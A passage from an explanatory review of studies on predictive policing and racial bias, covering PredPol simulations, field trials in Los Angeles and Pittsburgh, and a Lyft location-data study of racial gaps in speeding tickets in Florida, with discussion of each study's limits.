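The results changed over time, which these averages don't show. PredPol came to spread police less evenly across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, the one-month map in six, and the longer-history map in three. By the last day, using the longer-history map led to the most crime being detected in six of the eight settings. A city that judged the systems after a few weeks might choose PredPol and find a year later that another system would have worked better.

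Racial gaps didn't always grow. PredPol's gap in police relative to crime widened in six settings, and its gap in police numbers widened in four. Where a gap narrowed, the system had initially favoured one group of neighbourhoods and was moving towards the other. Semsar and colleagues warn that such a gap could close and then reopen in the opposite direction if the simulation ran longer.

The direction of the bias also conflicts with the usual account. PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods when it learned from aggravated assaults, as one might expect from the Oakland study, but in most settings it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods when it learned from all crimes. The neighbourhoods it then over-policed most often were mostly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, though Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, was also among them. Black neighbourhoods still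 received more police on average in most of the simulations.

The simulation is good evidence that the choice of offences can reverse a system's racial effect, but weak evidence about which neighbourhoods really get too many police, because "over-policed" here means having a larger share of officers than of recorded crime. If Baltimore's police recorded too many offences in Black neighbourhoods before 2019, the simulation counts the excess as real crime. It also assumes a uniform 40 percent reporting rate, which excludes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

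### Arrests in field trials

Real officers may respond to a forecast differently from simulated ones. Field trials can measure how forecasts affect arrests by comparing days or places that differ only in the patrol instructions, though these trials don't reveal who offended.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol in any spare time during their shifts. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The algorithm used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Across the three divisions, the racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day.

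The results inside the boxes are less reassuring. The table totals the arrests made there, with the figures for North Hollywood adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days.

| People arrested inside the boxes | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |
| **Total** | **169** | **326** |

Arrests in the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days. The Black share of those arrests rose from 49 to 56 percent, but a test that allows for differences between the divisions found no significant change in the racial mix. Even with an unchanged mix, many more Black people would be arrested in the boxes. Total arrests in the three divisions hardly changed, at 5,470 on analyst days and 5,325 on algorithm days, so the extra arrests may have replaced arrests elsewhere. But the boxes accounted for only 3 to 6 percent of all arrests,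 so an effect would be hard to detect in the division-wide totals.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's better choice of places. Its boxes had more recorded crime, and arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The explanation is sensible, but recorded crime is a weak benchmark if patrols also add to the record. The trial compares an algorithm with an analyst, so it can't show whether sending officers to hotspots is fair. Akpinar and colleagues describe the trial's researchers as affiliated with PredPol, and R Street Institute notes that several people who wrote an earlier report on the Los Angeles trials had a financial stake in the company.

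*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied another large American city, which it does not name, and reached a less favourable conclusion. In November 2019, the city's police department added two kinds of burglary to the offences PredPol forecast. The software kept calculating the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri used this change to compare boxes that officers saw with similar boxes that they did not see, after adjusting for past crime.

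Showing officers a box reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 shifts, or roughly 30 percent. Traffic incidents, which officers mostly discover themselves, appeared to rise by 0.8 per 1,000 shifts, though the evidence is weaker. Traffic arrests rose more for Black people than for White people, relative to the arrests that would have happened without the box. Arrests of White people for serious violence fell, while those of Black people did not change measurably.

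Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, and the estimates by race rest on small numbers of arrests. The findings don't necessarily contradict those from Los Angeles, because Jabri compares having a box on the officers' map with having none, while Brantingham and colleagues compare two ways of choosing boxes. The results also suggest that feedback depends on the offence. Patrols that deter burglary leave fewer burglaries to record in the next round of data, while patrols that stop more drivers produce more traffic records. This city did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts, so the extra records did not directly affect later forecasts.

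Patrols don't have to lead to arrests. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a year-long experiment with patrols in Pittsburgh, where department policy was for officers on these patrols to talk to residents and avoid heavy enforcement. The patrols went to places where forecasts predicted serious violence, and the two halves of each police zone took turns receiving them. Officers made more than 24,000 visits, and police analysts counted four arrests during the visits or in the half-hour after them, two for minor drug offences and two after emergency calls about domestic disturbances.

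Places with the extra patrols had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison places, a reduction of 25 percent, and 25 fewer non-White victims. The four arrests are too few to compare by race, but they show that a forecast need not start the cycle in the urn model, where every visit is assumed to produce records. Fitzpatrick and colleagues stress that the outcome depended on how officers behaved and that aggressive patrols could do substantial harm.

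### Speeding that a phone can measure

All these trials still rely on police records of crimes and arrests, but a phone can measure speeding without an officer or a caller. Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues used data from Lyft drivers in Florida. They first published the work as *High-frequency location data shows that race affects the likelihood of being stopped*, and then in *Science* as *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025).

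Lyft's app records each driver's location and speed every few seconds. The full data, from August 2017 to August 2020, contain more than 40 billion observations, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The published analysis uses 19.4 million of these observations, from 222,838 drivers. Aggarwal and colleagues compared each speed with the road's speed limit and linked the drivers to state records of their race and speeding tickets.

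Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding ticket than White drivers travelling at the same speed. According to Lyft, these drivers, who were Black, Hispanic, or Asian and Pacific Islander, also paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) reports that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

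Police files could not have supported this comparison because they leave out speeding drivers whom officers let pass, the problem Knox and colleagues hoped to solve with highway cameras. The speeds in the files can also be wrong. Earlier research on the Florida Highway Patrol found that officers wrote down lower speeds for White drivers than for minority drivers, so two drivers with the same speed on their tickets may have been driving at different speeds.

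### How large the difference is

The largest estimates of the gap amount to one extra ticket per 28 years of full-time driving and about one extra dollar in fines a year. These figures average over all driving, but only 3.4 percent of pings involved notable speeding. In 85.3 percent the driver was not speeding, and in another 11.3 percent the driver was only slightly over the limit, which officers rarely punish. If nearly all tickets come from notable speeding, the gap is about one extra ticket for each year of full-time driving at such speeds.

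The average also depends on whose driving it covers. Suppose officers treat everyone alike on one highway, but on another they give minority drivers 10 more tickets than White drivers for the same amount of speeding. Minority drivers do 80 percent of their speeding on the second highway, and White drivers do 20 percent of theirs there. The average harm to minority drivers is 8 extra tickets. If there are three White drivers for each minority driver, the average over everyone is only 3.5, because most drivers are White and would rarely have met the biased officers even if they had belonged to a minority.

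Aggarwal and colleagues appear to estimate an average over all drivers. American discrimination cases focus on harm to the protected group, so an average for minority drivers would be more useful in court. The same data could provide it, though less precisely, because the sample has fewer minority drivers. Researchers could also restrict the comparison to drivers who were clearly speeding. Selecting on measured speed is much safer than selecting on police stops, because an officer's suspicion does not determine how fast someone drives.

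Like Knox and colleagues' method for police stops, neither average covers decisions about where to send patrols.

### What carries over to other offences

For speeding, the data come close to measuring C, which police files never contain. If hardly anyone gets a speeding ticket without speeding, the chance of a ticket is the chance of speeding multiplied by the chance that officers punish it. The phones measure the first factor, so dividing the chance of a ticket by it gives the second. A model trained on tickets alone would rate minority drivers as about a quarter to a third more likely to speed than White drivers who drive in the same way. Insurers also treat tickets as a proxy for dangerous driving, since they typically raise a driver's premium after a speeding ticket (Cato Institute, 2023).

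The similar speeds are also a rare direct check on Han and colleagues' assumption that race and criminality are independent within a context, but they cover only one offence, speeding, and one unusual group, Lyft drivers. Lyft drivers have a financial reason to drive carefully, which probably makes the gap in tickets smaller than among drivers in general. If Lyft rejects applicants with many tickets, and officers ticket minority drivers more readily, minority drivers would also need to drive more carefully to be accepted. Equal speeds among Lyft drivers would then not imply equal speeds among all drivers.

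Among the offences that matter most to police forecasting, drug possession is the closest to speeding because officers usually discover it themselves. The Florida result makes unequal enforcement of drug laws more believable, but its 24 to 33 percent estimate can't be applied to drug possession. Phone data can show who is speeding but not who is carrying drugs, and a search is much more intrusive than a speed gun reading.

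Burglary usually enters police records because a victim reports it. The victim often doesn't know who did it, so the burglar's race can't influence whether the victim reports it, although it may influence whom police stop afterwards. The important missing number is the share of burglaries that victims report in each neighbourhood, as in Bogotá, and traffic enforcement data can't supply it.

Assault is even less like speeding, because the record depends on victims and witnesses, who can also accuse the wrong person. The speeding study provides almost no evidence about false accusations, because its drivers were speeding when they became liable for a ticket. It therefore can't help test Han and colleagues' conclusion that callers in New Orleans over-report innocent Black people.
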